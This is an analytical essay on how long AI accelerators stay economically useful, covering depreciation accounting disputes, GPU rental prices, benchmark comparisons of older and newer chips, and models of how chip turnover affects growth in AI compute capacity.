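Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers use depreciation lives of four to six years, based on how long their GPUs have lasted and how heavily they use them. This reply is partly circular, because Burry was disputing those schedules. But the customers have records of their own machines, which an outside investor lacks. In a 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the useful life of the company's chips, servers and networking gear at five to six years.

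CoreWeave's evidence is more direct. It plans to rent out A100s until at least 2029. With a six-year life, an A100 installed in 2022 would be fully written off in 2028, so some of these chips should keep earning money after their book value reaches zero. The company can't tell how much customers will pay by then, but contracts to supply a chip are stronger evidence than a statement that it still works. CoreWeave also has a lot at stake, because hardware is such a large share of its costs that a shorter life would greatly reduce its profits.

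Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a different argument at the DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) summarizes him as saying that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Microsoft gave much the same reason in 2022 for extending the useful life of its servers from four years to six.

Better software made the GB200 much cheaper to use after it went on sale, but such gains shrink as engineers approach the limits of the hardware, as they had with the H200. Software also keeps old chips competitive only if it helps them about as much as new ones. When programmers concentrate on the latest generation, an older chip may produce more tokens than before and still earn less, because the fall in token prices outweighs the extra output.

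Other supporters of long useful lives point out that older GPUs can be moved to lighter work. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that this can make a GPU's life two to three times as long, and suggested that GPUs may stay useful longer than ordinary processors because demand for running AI models is so strong. The weakness of this argument is that it relies on demand staying strong. Old chips have brought in good revenue in 2026 partly because new ones are scarce, and nobody knows whether the shortage will last six years.

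### What rents can show

Amazon's cloud began renting out A100s in November 2020 at a list price of about $4.10 per GPU per hour, and H100s in July 2023 at about $12.30. In June 2025 it cut the A100's price to about $2.75 and the H100's to about $6.90. The A100's price thus fell by a third in four and a half years, and the H100's by 44% in two. Large customers negotiate discounts and smaller clouds often charge far less, so these prices are a better guide to the trend than to what a typical customer paid.

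A fall of 44% in two years is about 25% a year. If earnings fall at that rate and running costs are like those of a GB200 rack, the office-computer model gives a chip an economic life of six to nine years. Rents can also rise, as the H100's did by 22% in September 2026. This rental history is hard to reconcile with Brightman's figures, under which an H100's earnings above running costs would drop by about 95% between its second and fourth years.

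If a chip rents for well above its running costs, an owner with spare power should keep it on. But the rent doesn't show how many chips of the same age have failed, because only the survivors are for rent. An advertised price also doesn't show how many hours customers pay for. A chip listed at $2 an hour and rented a quarter of the time earns less than one listed at $1 and rented all the time. Under a long contract, the customer may also be paying a price they agreed to years earlier, when the chip was new.

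Old chips can do as much work as before even when their rental prices fall. Lower prices may even increase AI research labor, because they make it cheaper for laboratories to rent the chips.

### The Footnotes Analyst on the accounting rules

Cooper, who writes for the investors' website The Footnotes Analyst, doesn't find the companies' useful lives unreasonable. Cooper argues, among other things, that costs differ less than useful lives do, because a company deducts only the part of the purchase price it doesn't expect to recover by selling the machine.

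Suppose two companies each buy an accelerator for $30,000. One plans to run it for six years, until it is worthless, and deducts $5,000 a year in depreciation. The other plans to sell it after three years for $12,000, and deducts $6,000 a year. The second company assumes a useful life half as long, but its yearly cost is only 20% higher. If whoever buys the used accelerator runs it for another three years, both accelerators do six years of work.

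Cooper also argues that managers have a reason to choose realistic useful lives, because if a life proves too long, they must later explain higher charges or a loss like Amazon's to investors. This safeguard is fairly weak, since the explanation may come years after the higher profits, and perhaps from different managers.

Cooper considers two accounting rules a bigger problem for investors. International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, as airlines do with an aircraft's frame and its engines. US rules don't require this, and the companies in this dispute report under US rules. For example, an installation might cost $100 million, with $70 million for accelerators that last four years and $30 million for power and cooling equipment that lasts ten. Depreciating the parts separately gives an expense of $20.5 million a year for the first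 four years. Using a single six-year life gives $16.7 million a year, so the company would report too little depreciation in the early years even though six years is close to the average life of the two parts.

Under the other rule, a company that revises a useful life spreads the remaining book value over the new remaining life and leaves the profits it has already reported unchanged. For example, a $6,000 server with a six-year life is depreciated by $1,000 a year, so its book value after three years is $3,000. If the owner then decides that the server will last only four years in all, the whole $3,000 is charged to the fourth year, three times the earlier yearly charge. The charge is too low in the first three years and too high in the fourth, so no year's charge is a good estimate of what it costs to keep such a server.

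Both problems make depreciation a poor guide to how much a company will need to spend on new equipment and to how much equipment it is retiring. Depreciation could jump because the company is scrapping accelerators, has bought more of them, or has changed an estimate.

Depreciation also starts only when equipment enters service. According to the National Law Review, the largest cloud companies had more than $100 billion of assets under construction in late 2025 that they had not begun to depreciate. Amazon reported $72 billion at the end of 2025, up from $47 billion a year earlier. These totals include buildings, but any accelerators among them were not yet reducing profits or running AI researchers.

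### Rajgopal's study of Meta

In November 2026, the accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to find out how much an outsider can learn about the age of a company's accelerators. Rajgopal published the assumptions in a spreadsheet so that readers could change them. Meta was a convenient choice because it has disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it has, and its figures are easier to interpret because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders. Even so, in a shorter version of the study in Forbes, Rajgopal calls for a fleet table that investors can audit.

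Rajgopal's main conclusion is that neither side's evidence proves its case. A company's accounting can be wrong even if its old chips still work, and chips that are replaced quickly can still have value. Neither fact shows whether the investment paid off, because a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn less from it than its investors could have earned elsewhere.

Much of the confusion arises because people value the same chip in different ways. Rajgopal distinguishes its book value, its value in use to the present owner, its resale value and the cost of replacing the work it does. The earlier example of a $30,000 accelerator, now three years old, shows how much these values can differ. All the numbers in the example are invented.

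| Measure | Value | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | $12,000 | purchase price less three years of a five-year schedule |
| Value in use | $14,900 | $6,000 a year above running costs for three more years, at 10% interest |
| Resale value | $8,000 | a dealer's offer |
| Replacement cost | $10,000 | a quarter of the price of a $40,000 chip that does four times the work |

The owner should keep this accelerator, because using it is worth more than selling it. A critic can correctly say that the accounts overstate the chip's worth by half compared with the dealer's offer, and the owner can correctly reply that the chip will earn more than its book value. The chip stays in use whichever measure of its worth they choose.

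Now suppose earnings above running costs drop to $3,000 a year. The owner expects $9,000 in total, less than the book value of $12,000. US rules would then require a write-down to the resale value of $8,000, although they usually apply this test to groups of assets rather than single chips. After discounting for interest, the remaining earnings are worth about $7,500 to the owner, so accepting the dealer's offer would be slightly better. The company would report a $4,000 loss, but the accelerator would keep running in someone else's data center.

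Each measure has a weakness. Outsiders can't observe value in use, which depends on managers' forecasts, and it is hard to separate what one chip earns from what the software, data and engineers working with it contribute. Resale prices come from a small market and swing with shortages. Rajgopal treats them only as a cross-check for a company like Meta that never sells its chips. Replacement cost is the most direct measure of obsolescence, but new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling, so the chip's price alone can be misleading.

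### Falling value and working chips

A chip can lose most of its value in three years and still be worth running for six. This happens in the office-computer model under the same illustrative assumptions as before, with earnings that fall by 33% a year. A chip's market value at each age is what a buyer would pay for its remaining earnings after running costs.

| Age in years | Market value, share of price | Book value, six-year life | Book value, three-year life | Work the chip can do |
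|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 32% | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 | 16% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 6% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | owner switches it off |

In this example, Burry and Brightman would be right that a six-year schedule with equal yearly charges overstates early profits, and Nvidia and CoreWeave would be right that the chip has a six-year life. A company could address both points by keeping the six-year life and charging more of the cost to the early years, which US accounting rules allow. If H100s in their third year still sell for nearly half the price of new ones, they seem to have held their value better than the chip in the example.

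When spending and output grow faster, the choice of depreciation schedule has a larger effect on a company's depreciation, but the actual lifetime of chips has a smaller effect on the working stock. The table below shows how depreciation changes if a company uses a three-year schedule instead of a six-year one, and how the working stock changes if chips actually last three years instead of six. Each row assumes at least six years of steady growth.

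| Yearly growth | Extra depreciation with a three-year schedule | Loss of working stock with a three-year service life |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 88% | 6% |
| 1.3-fold | 37% | 31% |
| none | 0% | 50% |

When spending is constant, a company deducts one year's spending annually on either schedule. The three-year schedule deducts a third of the cost of each of the last three years' purchases, and the six-year schedule deducts a sixth of each of the last six. When spending grows fast, most of the equipment is new, and the three-year schedule deducts twice as much for it each year as the six-year schedule. But the chips' actual service life hardly affects how many are in use, because few are old enough to retire.

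Spending grows more slowly than capacity because newer chips provide more computing capacity per dollar. AI capital spending grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, depreciating chips over three years instead of six would raise depreciation by 61%. Amazon's cloud division had $7.3 billion of depreciation and $14.2 billion of operating income in the first quarter of 2026, so this increase would reduce its operating income by up to about 30%. The true effect would be smaller because some of the depreciation is on buildings and on servers that already have five-year lives.

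Depreciation schedules don't change how much cash a company has, but they could still affect the number of working chips. If shorter schedules lowered reported profits and made investors less willing to fund new data centers, companies would order fewer accelerators. With output growing 2.5-fold a year and chips lasting six years, a 10% cut in one year's output would leave the working stock 6% smaller at the end of that year. Halving every chip's service life to three years would cause about the same loss.

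## How much research work an older chip can still do

In the table of falling values above, an accelerator does 100% of its original work until its owner switches it off. This is correct for operations per second, because a working chip doesn't slow down with age. But laboratories want their AI researchers to run on the best models available, and some of these are too large to run efficiently on older chips. A B200 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, but on one large model it does 11 times the work of an H100.

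### What peak operations leave out

Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy for real performance. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as one H100-equivalent because it performs as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it 1.4 times as fast. In SemiAnalysis's tests on DeepSeek R1, a model with about 670 billion parameters, H200s produced 746 tokens a second per chip when each user received 99 a second, while H100s produced 149 per chip at nearly the same speed per user.

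Memory size probably explains much of this fivefold gap. In 8-bit numbers, R1's parameters take up about 670 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s holds only 640 gigabytes, so the model needs a second server. A server with eight H200s holds 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves room for the data stored for each conversation. Memory speed matters too, because a chip fetches parameters again for every token it generates and does little arithmetic with each parameter.

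Links between chips can matter as much as memory. When running DeepSeek R1 at 76 tokens a second per user, B200s linked in groups of eight produced 2,423 tokens a second per GPU, while GB200s linked in racks of 72 produced 5,749, according to SemiAnalysis, although the two chips have almost the same rating. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* attributes the rack's advantage to its links, which carry 18 times as much data per GPU as the network between B200 servers. GPUs in a rack can exchange results while they are still calculating, but GPUs on the slower network finish calculating and then have to wait for the exchange.

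That test, from May 2026, found an advantage of up to 4.4 times for the rack at 125 tokens a second per user. In February, Patel and colleagues had found almost no advantage at 130 tokens a second, so newer software or different test settings probably explain the difference. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* index, however, the 428-billion-parameter model MiniMax M3 ran better on groups of eight chips, because the software that distributes requests limited the racks' performance.

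The rating can also overstate the advantage of new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the maximum speed at which a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) can write an answer rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. A B200 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100, so it would write a single answer about a third faster.

### Progress that old chips miss

In the 1950s the economist Robert Solow modelled technical progress as making every machine more productive, whatever its age. In a 1960 paper he assumed instead that progress improves only new machines, so each machine keeps the technology of the year it was built. Economists call this "embodied" progress because a firm has to buy a new machine to get it.

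AI has both kinds. For a fleet with several generations of chips,

research output = A × (e₁K₁ + e₂K₂ + e₃K₃ + …)

Each K is the capacity of one chip generation in H100-equivalents. Each e is the work that generation does per H100-equivalent, and A stands for gains that apply to every chip. Simply counting H100-equivalents amounts to setting every e to 1.

If A doubles, old and new chips both do twice as much research, and retiring the old ones removes the same share of the total as before. If only the newest chips improve, that share shrinks. Suppose output grows 2.5-fold a year in H100-equivalents, and each year's chips also do 1.5 times as much research per H100-equivalent as the previous year's. Output measured in research work then grows 3.75-fold a year, and with a three-year chip life the replacement share falls from 6.4% to 1.9%. The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, and Li's figures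 for the capacity to run agents suggest a larger one.

Better training is the clearest example of progress that helps old chips. When developers make a model more capable without making it larger, every chip that can hold the model benefits. Smaller models help old chips even more, because they need less memory. Some software improvements also work on many chips. In multi-token prediction, a model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them all at once. Patel and colleagues found that this helped on every chip they tested, and in one case it cut R1's cost per million tokens from 25 cents to 6 cents.

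4-bit arithmetic and very large systems of linked chips are features of new hardware, so a model's design can determine whether older chips benefit from an efficiency gain. A developer who builds a model around 72 linked chips and 4-bit numbers may make AI much cheaper to run, but the owner of an eight-chip Hopper server gets little of the benefit.

### What 4-bit numbers add

Numbers stored in fewer bits take up less memory, and a chip with the right circuits can multiply more of them at once. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have circuits for 4-bit floating-point numbers, but its older Hopper chips do not. Comparisons between the two generations therefore often change both the hardware and the number format. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* warns of this when it reports that a Blackwell B300 using 4-bit numbers gave 12 times the performance per dollar of a Hopper H100.

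SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* separates the effect of the newer chip from the effect of 4-bit numbers on a 744-billion-parameter model. At 80 tokens a second per user, a B200 produced 1.22 times as many tokens per dollar as an H200 when both used 8-bit numbers. Switching the B200 to 4-bit numbers multiplied its tokens per dollar by another 2.98, to 3.65 times the H200's 8-bit result. A B200 costs 1.38 times as much per hour, so each B200 produced about 1.7 times as many tokens as an H200 with 8-bit numbers and 5 times as many with 4-bit numbers. The B200's rating of 2.3 is therefore too high for the 8-bit test and too low for the 4-bit test.

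Tests on a single kind of chip support this. On a B300, 4-bit numbers raised output on a 397-billion-parameter model from 1,847 tokens a second to 4,547, according to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · B300 · Precision comparison*. They also reduce accuracy a little. In Patel and colleagues' checks, R1 scored very slightly better with 8-bit numbers than with 4-bit ones.

Epoch AI argues that number length usually doesn't affect its ratings, because a chip's peak speed tends to double when the numbers are half as long. But number length does affect the comparison between Hopper and Blackwell chips. A B200 performs 4.5 times as many operations per second as an H200 when each chip uses its fastest format.

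Older chips stay useful longer for training than for inference, because training is slower to adopt new number formats. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* found that two 16-bit formats each took about three years to reach half of new models and up to five to become the default. If 8-bit training followed that pattern, it would become standard around 2028, and the H100 supports it in hardware. For inference, Patel and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the top laboratories were all already using 4-bit numbers.

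### When engineers stop tuning for old chips

Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, came out in July 2026 with its parameters stored in a 4-bit format that takes up 1.56 terabytes. Hyperstack, a cloud company that rents out H100s, got the model running on 32 of them, the only grouping that suited both the model and an 80-gigabyte card. Hyperstack had to use a substitute program because the usual software for that format is designed for Blackwell chips.

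Old chips could run the model, but slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200* covers 35 setups tested in August 2026 with recorded coding-agent sessions, and lists no result at 30 tokens a second per user or above. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes this partly to the model's size but mainly to the lack of programs tuned for Hopper. Neither Nvidia nor the volunteers who maintain the main open-source software had made Hopper a priority for K3. Hopper chips had run R1 well for years because engineers kept improving the software.

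SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* gives the newer chip 169 times the output of the H200, but this figure may be misleading. The comparison lists the same 70 tokens a second for the H200 at every speed, probably because the site extended a single slow result across the whole range.

Vendors can stop supporting older chips altogether. Cao and colleagues say that major vendors no longer support their second-hand V100s, so an owner has to diagnose and fix problems alone. AMD's older chips had a similar problem in February 2026, when only its newest chip could run R1 with the work split between separate groups of GPUs.

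Engineers can still write software that an older chip lacks, but they can't add a missing circuit. On AMD's MI355X, 31 software improvements raised output on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro from 20 tokens a second per GPU to 2,256 in 26 days, according to the SemiAnalysis index. The MI355X was a new chip that started poorly, and a mature chip is unlikely to gain a hundredfold. Still, a bad result for an old chip on a new model may be a poor measure of what the hardware can do. Whether engineers write the missing software depends on how many of the old chips are still in use, and AI systems that write code make the work cheaper.

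### A 70-billion-parameter model on used V100s

The V100 is much harder to use for large models than the H100. Each of the 128 second-hand V100s in Cao and colleagues' cluster has 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger model in their tests, Llama 3.1 70B, needs about 140 gigabytes when its weights are stored as 16-bit numbers. The usual method is to split every layer of the model across several GPUs, which then have to exchange results at each layer, but the V100's links are too slow for that to work well.

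Cao and colleagues instead wrote software that runs the GPUs like an assembly line. Each GPU holds one or more whole layers and passes only its finished output to the next. The servers' ordinary processors handle the transfers so that the GPUs can keep calculating. This method needs only about 3 gigabytes a second between GPUs, a hundredth of what the links on a board can carry.

They compared the V100s with newer chips on two Llama models, using long prompts with short answers and short prompts with long answers. The table gives output per GPU as a share of an H100's.

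| Measure | V100 | A100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations | 13% | 32% | 228% |
| 8 billion parameters, long prompts | 6% | 42% | 214% |
| 8 billion parameters, long answers | 0.6% | 51% | 226% |
| 70 billion parameters, long prompts | 0.5% | 43% | 186% |
| 70 billion parameters, long answers | 1.5% | 52% | 238% |

Peak operations predict the B200's performance fairly well here. They underestimate the A100's, whose memory is nearly half as fast as the H100's, and greatly overestimate the V100's. However, the B200 ran a much newer version of the software than the A100 and H100, which may help explain why it did eight times the H100's work on the larger model in another test with real chats.

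On the 70-billion-parameter model with long prompts, all 128 V100s together produced 1,512 tokens a second, against 37,045 for eight B200s, though the paper calls the V100s' throughput on that model competitive. The 1,512 figure is exactly eight times the result for a group of 16, so it seems to have been calculated from that result rather than measured. The V100s also used about 40 times as much electricity per token as the B200s.

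Cao and colleagues report that the V100s deliver about three times the B200s' throughput per dollar, but they compare the price of bare V100s with the price of a complete B200 system. With servers and network included, the V100s cost about $22,000 in all, and their advantage nearly vanishes on long prompts but is still almost threefold on long answers.

Cao and colleagues also fitted a curve to second-hand prices:

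P(t) = P₀ × exp(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age in months, and τ sets how quickly the price falls. When β is above 1, the percentage decline speeds up as the chip ages. The fitted β is 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the 40-gigabyte A100. The V100's price fell from $10,000 in 2018 to $60 by March 2026, and the A100's fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. The fit is less exact than its statistics suggest. For May 2024, the formula gives about $715 for a V100, but Cao and colleagues paid $215, perhaps because they bought in bulk.

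Used prices are some evidence of research capacity here, even though a fall in price doesn't by itself reduce that capacity. A V100 sold for 1% to 3% of the price of an A100, depending on the A100's memory. It also did 1% to 3% of an A100's work on the 70-billion-parameter model, although its peak operations per second are 40% of the A100's.

### Output per joule on a small model

An older chip does much better with a model that fits in its memory. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on one accelerator at a time. The model attempted 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, and another AI judged each result against an expert's. The paper valued each win or tie at the expert's working time multiplied by the median wage for the job, then subtracted the cost of running the model and divided by the energy it used.

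| Chip | Net value per megajoule | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $402 | $299–532 |
| H200 | $391 | $275–532 |
| B200 | $536 | $388–722 |

The B200 did a third better than the H100, but their uncertainty intervals overlap and account only for the choice of tasks. The H200's extra memory brought no visible gain. AMD's MI350X, which is newer than the H100, earned only $124. On R1, however, SemiAnalysis reports that GB200 racks produce 8 to 23 times as many tokens per megawatt as H100s, depending on how fast each user receives them. A Hopper chip can therefore be nearly competitive on energy or far behind, depending on the model.

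Zeinali and colleagues also tested a much larger model, GLM 5.2, which did not fit on eight H100s and needed eight H200s. It produced work worth $74 per task, compared with $65 for the small model on a single H100. For this kind of office work, using a model that fit on the older chip reduced the value per task by only about 13%. The better model may well have a larger advantage in research. The judge was also unreliable, agreeing with human experts on only 23 of 32 results.

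Splitting the small model across eight H100s cut the running time by 22% but used 3.2 times as much energy. An owner of old chips who wants the most total output should therefore run many separate copies of a small model rather than a few faster ones.

### One fleet counted three ways

Suppose a company owns 100,000 A100s, 100,000 H100s and 100,000 B200s. Each H100 supports 15 researcher-equivalents, the median from the estimate for OpenAI. The other chips support more or fewer, depending on how they compare with the H100 in peak operations, output on Llama 70B with long answers, or output on R1 at about 76 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis has no R1 result for the A100, so the last column assumes that A100s do none of this work.

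| Researcher-equivalents, millions | By peak operations | By output on Llama 70B | By output on R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0 |
| H100 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| B200 | 3.41 | 3.57 | 16.25 |
| Total | 5.39 | 5.85 | 17.75 |
| Share from A100s and H100s | 37% | 39% | 8% |

With Llama 70B, the total rises by 9% when answers are long, and long prompts would instead lower it by 8%. Counting by peak operations is therefore about right for a model of this size. With R1, the total more than triples.

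That tripling depends on which chip the figure of 15 AI researchers was measured on. If the company had instead measured them on B200s and found 34 per chip, as the ratings predict, each H100 would support only about 3, and the total would fall to 3.7 million. Older chips contribute 8% of the total either way. That share is the number that matters for chip lifetimes, because it is how much research labor the company would lose by retiring everything except its B200s.

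### Giving the lighter work to old chips

The 8% figure is based on the assumption that old chips have to run the same large model as new ones. Old chips could be worth more if they handled smaller models, experiments and customer requests instead, which would free new chips for research.

The numbers support this reply. An H100 produces 9% as many tokens as a B200 on R1, but 42% as many on Llama 70B. Suppose the company's customers are happy with the smaller model and need exactly as many tokens as the A100s and H100s can produce. All 100,000 B200s can then do research. If the company retires its older chips, about 64,000 B200s have to serve customers instead, and research labor falls by 64%. If there were no lighter work to give the older chips, retiring them would reduce research labor by only 8%. The 37% figure from peak operations falls between these two by coincidence.

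Old chips are therefore most valuable to a company with plenty of work that a modest model can do. If customers insist on the largest models, or will switch to a competitor to get them, the H100s free up far fewer B200s. Zeinali and colleagues' test of office tasks suggests that a 27-billion-parameter model is suited to a good deal of work, but paying customers may not accept answers that are 13% less valuable.

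Older chips suit some experiments better than others. Training needs GPUs to exchange updates constantly, and Cao and colleagues warn that the V100's links, a third as fast as the H100's, would slow it down. Small experiments that fit in one server mostly avoid this problem, and AI researchers will want to run many of them. But testing how a model trains in 4-bit numbers, or across a rack of 72 chips, requires the new hardware.

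## What turnover does to growth when chip output slows

Whether chips last three years or six makes little difference to the working stock while output grows 2.5-fold a year, but that pace may not last. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world GDP, and using up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the buildout. Factory capacity is another limit. AI 2027 estimates that AI chips took up at most 3% of the advanced production lines of TSMC, their dominant manufacturer, in 2023, and could take up to 40% by 2027. It forecasts that growth in the number of chips will then slow from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold.

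### Output that stops growing

In the earlier illustrative series, output grew 2.5-fold a year and reached 97.7 in year 6. Suppose it then stays at 97.7.

| Year | Stock, three-year life | Growth | Stock, six-year life | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 152 | 150% | 162 | 152% |
| 7 | 234 | 54% | 259 | 60% |
| 8 | 293 | 25% | 354 | 37% |
| 9 | 293 | 0% | 445 | 26% |
| 10 | 293 | 0% | 527 | 18% |
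| 11 | 293 | 0% | 586 | 11% |
| 12 | 293 | 0% | 586 | 0% |

The stock keeps growing for a while because the retiring chips come from the small batches of earlier years. With a three-year life, owners add 97.7 in year 7 and retire only the 15.6 they bought in year 4. Growth ends when the chips from year 6, the first batch of 97.7, retire, because from then on owners retire as much as they add. This happens in year 9 with a three-year life and in year 12 with a six-year life.

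Chip lifetime also determines the size at which the fleet levels off. The fleet then contains one batch of 97.7 for every year that a chip lasts, which is 3 × 97.7 = 293 if chips last three years and 6 × 97.7 = 586 if they last six. The shorter lifetime makes the fleet 6% smaller in year 6 and 50% smaller in year 11.

How much growth is left when output stops rising depends on how fast it rose before:

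final stock ÷ stock when output levels off = L × (1 − 1/G) / (1 − G⁻ᴸ)

If chip output levels off after growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock of working chips can still grow 1.9-fold in total if chips last three years, or 3.6-fold if they last six. If output had been growing only 1.3-fold a year, the stock can grow 1.3-fold with three-year chips or 1.7-fold with six-year chips, because the old batches are closer in size to the new ones that replace them.

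If owners instead lose a constant fraction of the stock each year, with the same average lifetimes, the stock approaches the same ceilings but never reaches them. The gap halves every 1.7 years at a loss rate of a third, and every 3.8 years at a sixth. Even if chips lasted forever, the stock wouldn't keep growing exponentially. It would gain 97.7 every year, so its growth rate would fall from 60% in year 7 to 15% in year 12 and below 10% by year 16.

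Counting retirements, which Epoch AI leaves out of its totals, would also matter much more in a plateau. In year 12 of this series, cumulative sales would total 748, which is 28% more than the working stock if chips last six years and 2.6 times the stock if they last three.

Old chips would also make up more of the fleet. According to Epoch AI, each generation of Nvidia chips typically fell below half of the company's total installed capacity about four years after its introduction, while that total was growing 2.3-fold a year. If chips last six years, the three oldest yearly batches supply half of the capacity once the fleet reaches its ceiling, compared with 6% while it grows 2.5-fold a year. It would then matter a great deal whether old chips can run the latest models.

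### The same number of chips, but better ones

Flat output in H100-equivalents is a harsh assumption. If performance per chip kept improving 1.6-fold a year, output would stay flat only if factories made 37.5% fewer chips each year. In a milder slowdown, factories would make the same number of chips each year while designers kept improving them.

Output then grows 1.6-fold a year, from 97.7 in year 6 to 156 in year 7, 250 in year 8 and 400 in year 9. If chips last three years, the stock grows by 92% in year 7, 72% in year 8 and 60% a year from year 9. If they last six years, growth slows more gradually, from 96% in year 7 to 78%, 70%, 65% and 62% in the following years, and reaches 60% in year 12. From then on, both stocks grow at the same rate, but the three-year stock is 20% smaller.

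In this case every new chip eventually replaces an old one, so replacement accounts for 100% of production measured in chips. Measured in capacity, it accounts for only 24% with a three-year chip life and 6% with a six-year life. The capacity to run AI researchers still grows by 60% a year after the number of chips stops growing, so the number of chips alone doesn't show whether the world is adding AI researchers.

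### A fall in output

Output could also fall. AI 2027 estimates that TSMC has about 90% of its market, so a war, an earthquake or an export ban that hit this one company could remove most of the supply. The table below shows two illustrative shocks that begin in year 7. In one, output halves to 48.8 and stays there, and in the other it stops.

| Year | Output halves, three-year life | Output halves, six-year life | Output stops, three-year life | Output stops, six-year life |
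|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 152 | 162 | 152 | 162 |
| 7 | 186 | 210 | 137 | 161 |
| 8 | 195 | 256 | 98 | 159 |
| 9 | 146 | 299 | 0 | 152 |
| 10 | 146 | 332 | 0 | 137 |
| 11 | 146 | 342 | 0 | 98 |
| 12 | 146 | 293 | 0 | 0 |

The stock continues to grow at first even though output has halved. For it to shrink in year 7, output would have to fall by 84% with a three-year life, or by 99% with a six-year life. The decline comes later, when the record batch from year 6 retires and a batch half its size takes its place. (That sudden drop is a product of the fixed life. With a constant loss rate of a third, the stock would creep up from 133 to 146 and never fall.)

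If output stops, a fleet with six-year chips still has 94% of its capacity after three years, and a fleet with three-year chips has none. The second result is realistic only if the chips physically fail. Owners who replace working accelerators every three years do so because better ones are available, and would keep the old ones if they couldn't buy more. At Titan's average failure rate of 4% a year, 88% of the chips would still work after three years. In a supply crisis, owners could therefore extend a three-year replacement schedule, but they couldn't do the same if the chips were breaking down after three years. Repairs would also become harder, because many of the spare parts come from the same factories.

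If chip output stops temporarily, the stock stays smaller for as long as the missing chips would have lasted. If output stopped only in year 7 and then returned to 97.7, the stock would be 97.7 smaller than it would otherwise have been for three or six years, depending on the chip lifetime. With a longer lifetime, the loss is a smaller percentage of the stock but lasts longer.

### A fleet with a fixed power supply

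Owners of a data center with no spare power have to remove old chips to install new ones. Suppose a 50-megawatt site holds 50,000 H100s, each using about 1 kilowatt including cooling and other equipment. If new chips do r = 2.5 times as much work per watt, the same power can run 125,000 H100-equivalents. After subtracting the 50,000 H100s removed, the site gains 75,000.

A fraction 1/r of the new capacity replaces what the owner removed, and the remaining 1 − 1/r adds to the total. For r = 2.5, 40% is replacement and 60% is growth.

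| Gain per watt, r | Where the figure comes from | Replaces old capacity | Adds capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | one year of the trend that AI 2027 assumes | 79% | 21% |
| 1.8 | Rubin against H100, as AI 2027 projected | 55% | 45% |
| 2.5 | the example above | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | CoreWeave's best case for Rubin against a GB200 rack | 10% | 90% |

Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* also gives the example of a full 50-megawatt site where new chips do twice as much computing per watt as the old ones. Replacing all the old chips would double the site's computing power, even though half of the capacity delivered would be replacement. A full site can therefore grow fast even when its replacement share is high. If efficiency improves 1.26-fold a year, chips take about four years to become 2.5 times as efficient.

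Fixed power also reverses the effect of chip lifetimes. Suppose the owner replaces either a third of the site every year (a three-year life) or a sixth (a six-year life), while efficiency improves 1.26-fold a year. Capacity grows 1.26-fold a year either way. But the three-year fleet is newer on average, so the site has 81% of the capacity it would have if every chip were new, compared with 61% for the six-year fleet. The shorter life gives the owner a third more capacity from the same power, but requires buying twice as many chips each year, measured by the power they use.

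This works only if there are enough chips to buy, and it applies better to single sites than to the whole industry. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data-center power roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. A company whose power supply grows that fast can install most new chips without removing old ones.

### A fixed budget

With a fixed yearly budget, owners only have to replace the chips that retire, and they can install new chips without removing working ones. If a dollar buys r times as much capacity as it did when the retiring chips were new, restoring the lost capacity takes 1/r of the budget. For r = 2.5, this is again 40%.

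Epoch AI says chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a dollar buys 2.5 times as much after three and a half years. If chips kept improving at that rate, the stock would keep growing 1.3-fold a year even if spending stayed flat indefinitely. As in any stock growing at that rate, replacement would take 46% of the budget if chips lasted three years and 21% if they lasted six. The rest would add capacity, which is why Epoch AI can say that flat spending would still increase the stock for years.

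Under a fixed budget, a longer chip life gives the owner more capacity. If the whole budget goes on chips, capacity is 31% lower with a three-year life than with a six-year life. But the budget usually also has to cover electricity and maintenance, and an owner who keeps chips longer has more of them to run. If running a chip costs 6.3% of its purchase price each year, as for the GB200 rack, running costs take 27% of the budget with a six-year life and 16% with a three-year life, which narrows the gap in capacity to 20%.

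### How much research growth survives a plateau

If companies use a constant share of their chips for research, the number of researcher-equivalents grows as

growth in research labor = growth in working stock × growth in efficiency

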